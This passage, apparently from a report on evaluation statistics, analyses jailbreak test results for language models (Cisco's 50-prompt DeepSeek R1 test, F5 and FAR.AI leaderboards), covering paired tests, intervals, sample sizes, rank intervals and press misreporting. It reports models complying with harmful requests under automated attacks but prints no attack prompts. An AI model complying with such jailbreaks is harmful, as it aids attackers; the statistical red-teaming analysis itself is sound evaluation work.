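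A perfect score removes this problem. The attack never failed against R1, so there is no prompt on which it succeeded only against the other model, and c must be 0. Every failure against the other model is then a discordant pair, so b is simply the number of failures. The formula shrinks to

p = 2/2^b.

With two failures for Llama, the p-value is 2/4, or 0.50. With seven for GPT-4o it is 2/128, or about 0.016, and with 37 for o1-preview it is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The same shortcut works when one model scores 0%, with b as the number of successes against the other model. The shortcut requires that both models were tested on the same prompts, which Cisco did not confirm. Fisher's test and McNemar's test lead to the same conclusion in all three comparisons.

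Pairing normally makes a comparison more sensitive, because the same items tend to be hard for different models. Chandrahas (2026) relies on this in *evalci* when reanalysing a published comparison for which only totals were available, using an unpaired test and arguing that a paired one could only have found more significant gaps. That argument does not apply when one model has a perfect score, because the two models then share no failures and there is no common difficulty for pairing to remove. For R1 and GPT-4o, the paired p-value is slightly higher than the unpaired one.

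*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) used the exact McNemar test to compare the success rates of two variants of each attack on the same 100 prompts. The test uses only discordant pairs, which here are prompts on which one variant succeeded and the other failed. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attack succeeded on 52 prompts in the first variant and 28 in the second (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶). That p-value fits 26 discordant pairs favoring the first variant and two favoring the second. Another attack succeeded on no prompts in either variant, so there were no discordant pairs to test.

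### Less conservative tests

Exact tests keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but often far below, which makes them more likely to miss real differences. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-alarm rates of five paired tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact McNemar test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%.

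Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version of McNemar's test, whose false positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5% in any scenario. The asymptotic version, which uses a bell-curve approximation, went above 5% in 29% of scenarios but never above 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact test in any situation, and also advise against the asymptotic test with a continuity correction. The evalci software uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected test for more.

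The table gives p-values for several scores against a model with 50 out of 50. The scores of 46, 45 and 44 are hypothetical.

| Other model's successes | Fisher | Exact McNemar | Mid-p McNemar | Asymptotic McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (Llama 3.1) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 46 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.046 |
| 45 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 44 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 43 (GPT-4o) | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
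| 13 (o1-preview) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The choice of test changes the verdict only for scores of 45 and 46. As with intervals, a tester should still choose before seeing the results. (These p-values also ignore the fact that R1 has several rivals, which calls for a stricter threshold.)

For separate samples, the main alternatives to Fisher's test are unconditional tests such as Barnard's (1945). Fisher's test includes only outcomes with the observed total number of successes. An unconditional test includes every pair of scores the two models could have had, calculates the p-value for each possible common success rate and keeps the largest. It still controls false alarms, but is less conservative because it includes more possible outcomes.

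*Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) uses the example of a medical trial in which 7 of 34 children survived on a standard dose of a drug and 1 of 34 survived on a high dose. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054 and an unconditional test gives 0.028. Likewise, if two models score 50 and 45 out of 50, the difference is not significant by Fisher's test but is significant by a common version of Barnard's. If they score 50 and 48, it is far from significant by either test. Defenders of Fisher's test reply that the total number of successes across both models provides almost no information about which model is weaker, so the calculation should treat that total as fixed.

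### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be. The textbook interval for a difference adds the two Wald variances, which are both zero when each model scores 0% or 100%, so the interval has zero width.

Newcombe (1998), in *Improved confidence intervals for the difference between binomial proportions*, builds on Wilson intervals instead. Let d be the observed difference p̂₁ − p̂₂, and let the Wilson intervals for the two models run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂. For separate samples, the limits are

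lower = d − √[(p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²]

upper = d + √[(u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²].

For R1 and GPT-4o, d is 14 percentage points. R1's Wilson interval extends 7.1 points below its score, and GPT-4o's extends 7.0 points above. The lower limit is therefore 14 − √(7.1² + 7.0²), or 4.0 points. R1's score cannot rise above 100%, so the upper limit depends only on the 12.2 points that GPT-4o's interval extends below its score. It is 14 + 12.2, or 26.2 points.

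| R1 compared with | Observed gap (percentage points) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4 | −3.7 to 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 4.0 to 26.2 |
| o1-preview | 74 | 58.7 to 84.1 |

The attack's true success rate could be slightly lower on R1 than on Llama, or more than 13 points higher. The interval for GPT-4o excludes zero, which agrees with the tests, but the true gap might be as small as four points.

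When both models are tested on the same prompts, Newcombe's method corrects for the correlation between their results. That correlation is undefined when either model scores 0% or 100%, and the method then sets it to zero, so the intervals in the table apply whether or not the models shared their prompts. In calculations for 9,100 combinations of sample size and true rates, the method's paired intervals contained the true difference 96.7% of the time on average and never less than 90.3%. The textbook paired interval averaged 85.4%, and in the worst case it almost never contained the true difference.

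An older "exact" paired interval assumes that the share of discordant pairs in the sample is the true share. When one model scores 0% or 100%, any discordant pairs all go the same way, so the interval's upper limit equals the observed gap and wrongly rules out a larger true gap. For R1 and GPT-4o, the observed gap is 14.0 points and the interval runs from 2.5 to 14.0.

### "Times more likely" when one count is zero

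Official reports and news stories often express a difference as a ratio. NIST reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Ratios are unstable when the smaller count is low. If two models faced 50 tasks each, a ratio of 12 could mean 24 successful attacks on the first model and 2 on the second. The ratio would be 24 if the second model had 1 successful attack, and 8 if it had 3.

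If the smaller count is zero, the ratio is infinite or undefined. It also depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures. The attack succeeded 1.04 times as often on R1 as on Llama, but it failed on two prompts against Llama and none against R1, so the ratio of failures is infinite.

A traditional fix is to add 0.5 to each model's count, so that zero becomes 0.5. The ratio of Llama's resisted prompts to R1's is then 2.5/0.5, or 5. The choice of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the ratio depends heavily on it.

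| Model | Prompts resisted (R1: 0) | Ratio to R1, adding 0.1 | Adding 0.5 | Adding 1 | 95% interval, adding 0.5 | 95% score interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 21 | 5 | 3 | 0.25 to 102 | 0.5 to infinity |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 71 | 15 | 8 | 0.9 to 256 | 1.9 to infinity |
| o1-preview | 37 | 371 | 75 | 38 | 4.7 to 1,190 | 10 to infinity |

The half-count interval for GPT-4o includes 1, the ratio for no difference, although the difference is significant in every test in the earlier table. All three half-count intervals have a finite upper limit, even though the observed ratio is infinite. Fagerland and colleagues recommend against this method for samples smaller than 75. They prefer the Koopman score interval, in the last column, which contains every ratio that a chi-squared test would not reject and has no upper limit when the smaller count is zero.

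The score interval supports the claim that GPT-4o resists at least about 1.9 times as often as R1, but these data can't give a valid upper limit for that ratio. The two counts and the difference in percentage points are easier to understand than the ratio and don't require adding 0.5 to a count of zero.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose an attack never succeeds on one model and succeeds 2% of the time on another. With 50 or more prompts per model, the difference is significant under the exact tests only if the attack succeeds at least six times on the second model. With 50 prompts it succeeds once on average, so the tests would almost never detect the difference. An 80% chance of at least six successes requires about 394 prompts per model.

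The same calculation applies to rates near 100%, with failures in place of successes. Llama scored 96% and R1 scored 100%. If those were their true rates, a tester would need about 197 prompts per model to tell them apart.

| True rates | Prompts per model for 80% power | Power with 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 2%, or 98% and 100% | 394 | 0.05% |
| 0% and 4%, or 96% and 100% | 197 | 1.4% |
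| 0% and 10%, or 90% and 100% | 78 | 38% |
| 0% and 20%, or 80% and 100% | 39 | 95% |

Even if the attack's true success rates were 100% on R1 and 96% on Llama, a test with 50 prompts would find a significant difference only about once in 70 tries, so a non-significant result was almost certain.

The required number of prompts is roughly 8 divided by the gap, expressed as a proportion, if one true rate is exactly 0% or 100%. More prompts are needed if both models have some successes and some failures. The mid-p McNemar test needs only five discordant pairs instead of six, which reduces the 394 prompts to about 335. With 2,006 prompts per model, as Conley and Chang used in 2026, a tester could detect a gap of about 0.4 percentage points from a model at 0%.

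### Showing that two models are equivalent

A test with a 1.4% chance of detecting a difference cannot rule one out, and neither can identical scores. In one comparison in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 0 of 20 valid items under each of two prompts. The p-value was 1, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −16 to +16 percentage points.

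To show equivalence, the tester must first set an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. The tester then assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin and looks for evidence against that, whereas an ordinary test starts by assuming no difference. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. Newcombe explains that this amounts to checking whether a confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. Tests at the 5% level require a 90% interval.

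The 90% interval for the difference between R1 and Llama runs from −1.8 to 11.4 percentage points. It includes zero and extends past ten, so the test was too small to show either a significant difference or equivalence within a ten-point margin.

If Llama had also scored 50 out of 50, the 90% interval would have been −5.1 to +5.1 points, enough to establish equivalence within ten points but not within five. This approximate interval is slightly too narrow, because one true rate could be 100% and the other as low as the exact one-sided bound of 94.2%, a gap of 5.8 points. Two perfect scores establish equivalence within five points only with at least 59 prompts, and within two points only with at least 149.

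Some software, such as the evalci library, makes equivalence look much easier to show than it is. The library reports a bootstrap interval alongside each paired test. When two models both have perfect scores on the same prompts, that interval has zero width, so it appears to prove equivalence within any margin.

The equivalence margin should reflect the harm at stake. A margin of ten percentage points may be reasonable for two models that nearly always comply with an attack. Near 0%, the same margin would let a tester treat a model that never helps an attacker as equivalent to one that helps 5% of the time, which few buyers would accept.

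A developer releasing a new version may only need to show that it is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. A non-inferiority test does this using only one of the two one-sided tests. The tester can keep prompts that have a result for only one of the models, for instance because the other timed out. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes methods that combine complete and incomplete pairs.

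Testers planning an equivalence test should also allow for a few stray results. If the attack's true success rate is 99% on both models, the models are equivalent, but samples of 149 prompts per model would both show 100% success only 5% of the time. At least one attack would usually fail, and the tester would then need a larger sample to establish the two-point margin.

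## Ranking dozens of models

A ranking can separate models that are equally safe. Suppose that 30 models all fail on exactly 5% of harmful requests, and a tester gives each model its own random sample of 50. Each model has a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of resisting all 50, so on average about 2.3 of the 30 have an attack success rate of 0%. At least one model does in 91% of repetitions of the test, and the worst model's rate is 12% or more in about two thirds of them.

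### Selection bias at the top and bottom of a table

Over many such runs, the best score averages 0.2% and the worst 12.1%. On new prompts, the models with those scores would both average 5%. This is selection bias, the effect of picking out extreme scores.

The bias remains when the models' true failure rates differ. Suppose one model fails on 1% of requests and the other 29 fail on 5%. The better model scores 0% in 60.5% of runs, but an average of 2.2 other models also score 0% in each run. A buyer who picks at random among the models with the lowest score gets the better one only about 24% of the time.

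Selection also undermines the usual one-sided upper bound of 5.8% for 0 successes in 50. If all 30 models had a true rate of 6%, that bound would be wrong for every model that scored 0%. Each model has only a 4.5% chance of scoring 0%, within the bound's 5% error allowance. But at least one of the 30 would score 0% in 75% of runs, and readers look at that model first.

A simultaneous bound limits the chance of any error in the whole table to 5%. The simplest method divides the allowance by the number of models:

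(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05/30, so p = 1 − (0.05/30)^(1/50) = 12.0%.

For 30 models, the bound for 0 out of 50 therefore rises from 5.8% to 12.0%. The bound grows slowly with the number of models, from 9.1% for six to 14.1% for 100. To bring it back to 5.8% for 30 models, the tester needs 107 prompts per model.

If all the models face the same 50 prompts, an average of 2.3 models still score 0%, but the zeros tend to occur together. In the extreme case, the models all fail on the same requests, so all 30 score 0% in 7.7% of runs and none does in the rest. In a milder case, one request in ten is troublesome and each model fails on half of those requests and no others, so the chance of at least one score of 0% is 61%.

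In the milder case, sharing prompts also reduces the standard deviation of the gap between two models from 4.4 percentage points to 3.2. But if the sample contains few troublesome requests, every model looks safer than it is. The 12.0% bound is valid with or without shared prompts, because dividing the error allowance among the models works for any dependence between their scores.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

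Thirty models form 30 × 29/2 = 435 pairs. If all the models are equally safe and each test has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, on average about 22 pairs will appear significantly different. Exact tests on small samples produce fewer false alarms, but still too many. In the opening example, Fisher's exact test finds a significant difference between the best and worst models in at least 62% of runs.

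The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false finding, at or below 5%. For 435 pairs, the threshold is 0.000115. With 50 prompts per model, a model at 0% differs significantly only from models on which at least 13 attacks (26%) succeed, whereas six successes are enough for a single planned comparison.

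Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m. If it passes, the tester compares the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on. At the first failure, the tester stops and treats that pair and all later ones as unresolved. The threshold can rise because each pair that passes leaves fewer chances for a false finding.

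Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient method in 1995. The tester again sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the k smallest as findings. This keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false, to at most 5%, so a table with 200 findings could contain about ten false ones. The guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, which a full set of pairwise comparisons may not satisfy. A stricter version divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m and works under any dependence.

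A false discovery rate of 5% may be acceptable to a researcher looking for patterns to follow up, but it is a poor basis for a published ranking, where a single false finding can put a company's model in the wrong place.

### All 15 pairs in the Cisco test

The six models in Cisco's 2025 test form 15 pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's exact score is missing, so only ten p-values can be calculated. The p-values in the table assume a separate sample for each model, since Cisco did not confirm that the models shared prompts.

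| Pair | Successes out of 50 | Fisher p-value | Survives Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and o1-preview | 50 and 13 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 and o1-preview | 48 and 13 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | Yes |
| R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 and 18 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 and 18 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |
| GPT-4o and o1-preview | 43 and 13 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Yes |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 and 18 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
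| R1 and GPT-4o | 50 and 43 | 0.012 | No |
| Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o | 48 and 43 | 0.16 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview | 18 and 13 | 0.39 | No |
| R1 and Llama 3.1 | 50 and 48 | 0.49 | No |

The first six p-values are far below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, so those gaps remain significant whatever Gemini scored. They would also be significant under the exact McNemar test if the models had been tested on the same prompts.

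The gap between R1 and GPT-4o looked significant on its own but is not significant here. At most four of Gemini's five comparisons could have smaller p-values than this one, because no score would put Gemini far enough from both GPT-4o and Claude. Even if four did, the threshold for R1 and GPT-4o would be 0.05/5, or 0.01.

Whether this gap counts as significant depends on the correction method and the set of comparisons. It is significant under Benjamini–Hochberg but not under the stricter version of that method. If a tester dropped Gemini and analysed only the other ten pairs, the gap would also be significant under Holm's method, because the p-value of 0.01248 would be just below the threshold of 0.0125 at this step. Testers should therefore fix the list of models and comparisons before they see the results.

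### Building rank intervals

A rank interval gives the range of leaderboard positions that the data allow for a model. If rank 1 is the most resistant of M models, the interval for a model runs from

1 + (the number of models significantly safer than it) to M − (the number significantly less safe).

The Cisco results give these intervals if all five of Gemini's comparisons count as unresolved:

| Model | Reported ASR | Significantly safer rivals | Significantly less safe rivals | Rank interval |
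|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 26% | 0 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 0 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% to 96% | 0 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 2 | 0 | 3 to 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 2 | 0 | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 2 | 0 | 3 to 6 |

R1 had the worst score, but the data do not show that it was the least safe of the six.

The correction depends on how many models' ranks the tester wants to cover. A marginal interval has a 95% chance of covering the true rank of one model chosen in advance. To compute it, the tester applies Holm's method to that model's M − 1 comparisons, once in each direction, with a 2.5% error rate each time. Simultaneous intervals have a 95% chance of covering every model's true rank at once, which requires applying Holm's method to all M(M − 1) one-directional comparisons. With 30 models and 50 prompts each, the marginal interval for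 a model at 0% narrows only if another model has at least 10 successes, and its simultaneous interval narrows only if another model has at least 13. A tester who chooses which rank to report after seeing the results, such as the winner's, needs the simultaneous intervals.

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) tested marginal intervals of this kind on simulated leaderboards. When some models were truly tied, the intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with only 66% for intervals from bootstrap resampling. The resampled rankings almost always put tied models in some order, so they can make a chance ordering look stable.

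The same paper extends the method to new tasks. It calculates a model's rank interval on each task, then forms a new interval from a low value among the lower ends to a high value among the upper ends. If new tasks resemble the old ones, this interval predicts the model's rank on the next task. The method needs many tasks to guarantee high coverage. With five categories of harm and a 95% rank interval in each, the highest coverage it can guarantee without including every rank is about 62%. Guaranteeing 90% requires 39 categories.

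*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, July 2026) shows how much the intervals depend on what counts as one observation. It uses results from 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt. When every answer counted as a separate observation, each model had a clear rank. When each subject counted as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The second analysis estimates how the models would rank on new subjects, which is closer to what most readers want to know. Anyone building an attack leaderboard has to make a similar choice about whether to count each request or each category of harm as one observation.

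Very large tests have the opposite problem, because they can find statistically significant differences between models that are too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest an indifference margin, under which one model ranks above another only if its lead is significantly larger than, say, two percentage points. With that margin, the MMLU intervals overlapped even when every answer counted separately. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds similar rank sets from confidence intervals for differences and lets the ranking vary with the prompt.

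### Displaying ties at 0% and 100%

Models tied at 0% or 100% should share a position, such as "joint first", listed next to the raw count and the rank interval. Sorting them by name or release date would create an order that the data do not support.

Suppose three of 30 models score 0 out of 50, and eight others are significantly less safe than each of them under Holm's method. The leaderboard should list all three as joint first, with 0/50, a simultaneous upper bound of 12.0% and a rank interval of 1 to 22. The three intervals are identical because the p-value for a comparison with a model at 0% depends only on the other model's count. If two models score 50 out of 50 and 12 others are significantly safer than both, each of the two gets a rank interval of 13 to 30.

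Models with equal scores may have different true rates. Papers differ in how they define true ranks when models are equally safe. If the true rates of two models tie for first, Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, give both models a true rank of 1. Neuhof and Benjamini give each model the set of ranks 1 and 2, and require the interval to contain both ranks.

Khosravi and Huo also group models into tiers. A model is in tier 1 if no other model is significantly better, and in a lower tier otherwise. Being in tier 1 is weak evidence of quality, since a worse model is also placed there if the data can't distinguish it from the better ones. In the Cisco test, tier 1 would include Gemini.

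### Leaderboards that change as results arrive

Holm's method corrects for many comparisons but assumes that the tester analyses the results once. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions and checked the rankings 200 times as answers came in. Rank intervals from Holm's method with the exact McNemar test were wrong at least once in 30% of runs, rising to 51% with a bell-curve test. With a single planned check, the intervals were wrong in under 4% of runs for either test.

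Their alternative treats evidence as a gambler's winnings. For each ordered pair of models, a gambler starts with one unit and repeatedly bets a fixed fraction on the first model outscoring the second. If the first model is no better, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The method lists every possible ordering of the models, including ties. It discards an ordering once the gamblers who should not be winning under it hold an average of 20 units, and it reports only the conclusions that hold in every remaining ordering. It was wrong in 1.6% of the simulation runs.

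The method does not cover models added later, which is how most public leaderboards grow. The top models are also hard to rank. Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 395 language models on MMLU. Halfway through the questions, it had established the order of only 50% of the pairs among the top twenty models, compared with 91% among twenty models spread across the whole leaderboard.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found similar gaps in published rankings. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten did not meet the paper's standard for a resolved difference. Capability benchmarks like these usually have thousands of questions, far more than most attack tests.

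### What security leaderboards report

Two security companies, Cisco and F5, and a research nonprofit, FAR.AI, publish leaderboards of how well models resist attacks. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley announced Cisco's in March 2026, and in May Conley and Chang published the report on 15 closed models. Cisco sells a security product, AI Defense, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the May findings were meant to inform it. F5 bought the AI security firm CalypsoAI and now publishes a monthly leaderboard. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* ends by offering readers the same kind of testing through its product F5 AI Red Team. Both companies benefit if buyers conclude that every model needs extra protection, though neither has an obvious interest in which model ranks first.

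| Publication | Requests per model | Attempts | Judge | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco leaderboard (launch post) | No figure, though the site lists counts | Single prompts and multi-turn attacks | No details | None |
| Cisco's May report | 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks | One response per single prompt, about 4.8 attacks per conversation | Existing labels, not rechecked | 95% half-widths from the textbook formula |
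| F5 Labs' leaderboard | No figure | No figure | No details | None |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Up to 360 | 1,500 attack variants, screened in three stages | Three automated evaluators, checked against 600 human labels | 95% Wilson intervals, and lower bounds on cost |

Cisco's leaderboard gives each model a resistance score, the average of its resistance to single prompts and to multi-turn attacks. A score of 85% or more counts as "Excellent", 70% to 84% as "Good", 50% to 69% as "Fair" and anything lower as "Poor". The launch post says Cisco tested the models without added guardrails, and that the scores do not guarantee any model's safety.

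### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn rankings

The May report shows how much a model's rank depends on averaging single-turn and multi-turn results. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn ASR of the 15 models, at 7.89%. The report says this was 26.16 percentage points below the model's single-turn ASR, so the single-turn ASR was 34.05%, the fourth highest. The last column of the table applies the leaderboard's formula to the May figures.

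| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Average resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 86.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 54.3% |

GPT-5.4 ranks above Nova 2 Lite with equal weights, but the order reverses if multi-turn attacks get more than about 65% of the weight. Sampling error can't explain the reversal, since both gaps between the two models are much larger than their margins of error. The right weights depend on how attackers would use the model, so they can't be determined by a statistical test.

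Sampling error matters for the claim that Nova 2 Lite was best on multi-turn attacks. If each model faced about 466 independent attacks, the gap between Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 has a p-value of about 0.09 before correcting for multiple comparisons. With Holm's method applied to all 105 pairs, Nova 2 Lite is significantly safer than only eight of the 14 other models, so its rank interval is 1 to 7. Attacks in the same conversation are probably correlated, which would make the uncertainty larger.

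It is also unclear which model leads the single-turn ranking, even with 2,006 prompts. Claude Opus 4.5's rate corresponds to 44 successful attacks and GPT-5.4's to 55. The p-value for this difference is about 0.3 if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. A paired test might distinguish the models, but it requires the results for each prompt.

The unit of counting affects the multi-turn rates too. With about 4.8 attacks per conversation, an ASR of 7.89% could mean that attacks succeeded in about 8% of conversations, if the successes were concentrated, or in as many as 38%, if each success was in a different conversation. Changing a model's settings can matter even more. Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn ASR of 88.30% without its reasoning mode and 43.47% with it, and the two versions have separate places in the table.

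Conley and Chang's grid of models and harm categories mostly has five attacks per cell, and they warn that rates of 0% or 100% can arise by chance in such small cells. A cell with 0 successes out of 5 has a one-sided upper bound of 45%, and correcting for the number of cells would raise it. They also deliberately included prompts that often succeed, so the rates do not estimate how often attacks work in general.

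### F5's monthly scores

F5's main score, the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for models that take more sophisticated attacks or more computing power to break. It addresses a weakness of the ASR, which counts easy and difficult attacks equally. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gives the scores to two decimal places, but without a count of successes and attempts, readers cannot put an interval around them.

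| Model | May 2026 | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

All four scores fell in June and had recovered by August. A change in the test is a more likely cause than changes in the models, although F5 Labs described the falls as the latter, writing for example that OpenAI's smaller models "gave back much of their standing". Qwen3.5-397B's score fell 15 points in a month, yet it is an open-weight model, so anyone can download a copy that stays the same. F5 also adds new attacks to its test. The change affected some models more than others, so GPT-5.4 Nano went from four points ahead of GPT-5.4 Mini to eight points behind. A difference of one or two points between neighbours is therefore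 weak evidence that one model is more secure than the other.

F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026) says the July test covered 55 models, which form 1,485 pairs. It also reports another team's test of 26 models on 40 stories with harmful instructions hidden in them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ASR, at 35%. With one response per story, the 95% interval for that rate is 22% to 50%, and selection bias probably makes the lowest of 26 rates an underestimate.

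### FAR.AI's joint first place

FAR.AI's researchers assembled 1,000 attack variants at random from a list of known techniques, and an expert chose another 500. They tried every variant on four models in five domains, starting with eight requests per domain. Variants that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the domain's full set of 72. A variant that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak.

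Of the 1,000 random variants, 63 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the variants are treated as independent, five of the six pairwise differences between models remain significant after Holm's correction. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie for first, with a rank interval of 1 to 2, while Gemini is third and Grok fourth. FAR.AI reports only a lower bound on the cost of breaking each of the top two, which avoids ranking one above the other without evidence.

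The variants all build on 23 core strategies, so they are not fully independent and give weaker evidence than 1,000 separate attacks would. The judge's 23.6% miss rate also makes the 75% threshold hard to reach, because a variant that worked on every request would score only about 76% on average. If the misses were independent, it would fall short about a third of the time, or about nine times in ten at the 33% miss rate for biology. *AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that there may be more jailbreaks than it found, but argues that the judge's errors were similar enough across models to keep the comparison valid.

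### Choosing a model when the ranks are unresolved

The corrections limit false claims, such as a company's statement that its model is safer than a rival's. A buyer, however, has to choose some model even if the rank intervals of the top ten all overlap, and loses no safety by choosing either of two equally safe models. With no other information, choosing the model with the lowest ASR is sensible. In the earlier example with one better model among 30, doing so raised the chance of finding that model from 3% with a random choice to 24%.

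But an unresolved gap may still be large, so a buyer with much at stake should test further. In the same example, a shortlist of every model with at most one success in 50 would include the better model in 91% of runs, along with about eight ordinary ones. The buyer could then try 300 new prompts on each. The better model would have about three successes and the others about 15 each, so it would nearly always rank first. The prompts must be new because some models made the shortlist through lucky results on the old ones.

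Testing in stages can also save a lot of work. Khosravi and Huo stopped testing each of the 395 models once they could tell whether it belonged in the top three, and needed only 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation. If testing still can't separate the shortlisted models, the buyer can choose between them on price, capability or how well each works with the buyer's safeguards.

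## How test results become policy claims

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a 2025 commentary published by the think tank CSIS, called for a US ban on DeepSeek and stated that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the harmful prompts in Cisco's test. That figure was almost certainly GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR), so the model had blocked about 14%. The error turned a 14-point gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 into an 86-point gap.

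### From Cisco's post to a proposed ban

Cisco's own summary was already vague about how R1 compared with other models. The researchers contrasted R1's 100% attack success rate with other leading models, "which demonstrated at least partial resistance". That phrase covers both o1-preview, which resisted 37 of the 50 prompts, and Llama 3.1, which resisted two. Llama's 96% appeared only in a chart further down. One reader commented that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better".

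Later writers each kept a different part of the test:

| Writer | 50 prompts | Automated attack | Llama's 96% | Cisco's suggestion about training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyos | Yes | No | No | No |
| SecurityWeek | Yes | Yes | Only as the top of a range | Yes |
| TechRadar | Yes | Only in a quoted phrase | Yes | No |
| CSIS | No | No | No | No |

The 50 prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench, and an algorithm wrote the jailbreaks. Dyos, writing for Fortune, described the prompts as common jailbreaks or "trick questions". A reader of the article would conclude that 50 well-known tricks had worked on R1, and would not suspect that the algorithm may have made many attempts at each request. The article mentions only one other model, o1-preview, which had the lowest ASR of the six models.

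TechRadar included Llama's 96% attack success rate but attributed GPT-4o's 86% to a nonexistent model, "GPT 1.5 Pro". Readers could still see that R1 was not the only model with a high rate. Neither the Fortune article nor the think tank's showed this.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) also reported that Google's Gemini blocked 64% of prompts. If this figure has the same error, Gemini's ASR was 64%, or 32 successes out of 50. That is within the range SecurityWeek published, but it is weak evidence because it is inferred from an assumed error.

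CSIS left out both Llama and the sample size, and leaving out Llama mattered more to its argument. It contrasted DeepSeek's open-source design with the "more controlled approach" of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Llama 3.1 is American and anyone can download it, so someone who lost access to R1 could have used Llama for the same purpose with almost the same success.

The commentary also cites other research as finding that cybercriminals are 11 times more likely to exploit DeepSeek than other AI models, but it does not give the underlying rates or name the other models. The figure could not have come from Cisco's results, where the largest ratio, between DeepSeek and o1-preview, is only 3.8.

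CSIS also cited Chinese laws on access to data, a link between DeepSeek's login page and state-owned China Mobile, and weak encryption as reasons for the proposed ban. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had already restricted DeepSeek, but the commentary attributes those restrictions to concerns about how the app manages data, so they are not evidence that the 100% figure influenced a government.

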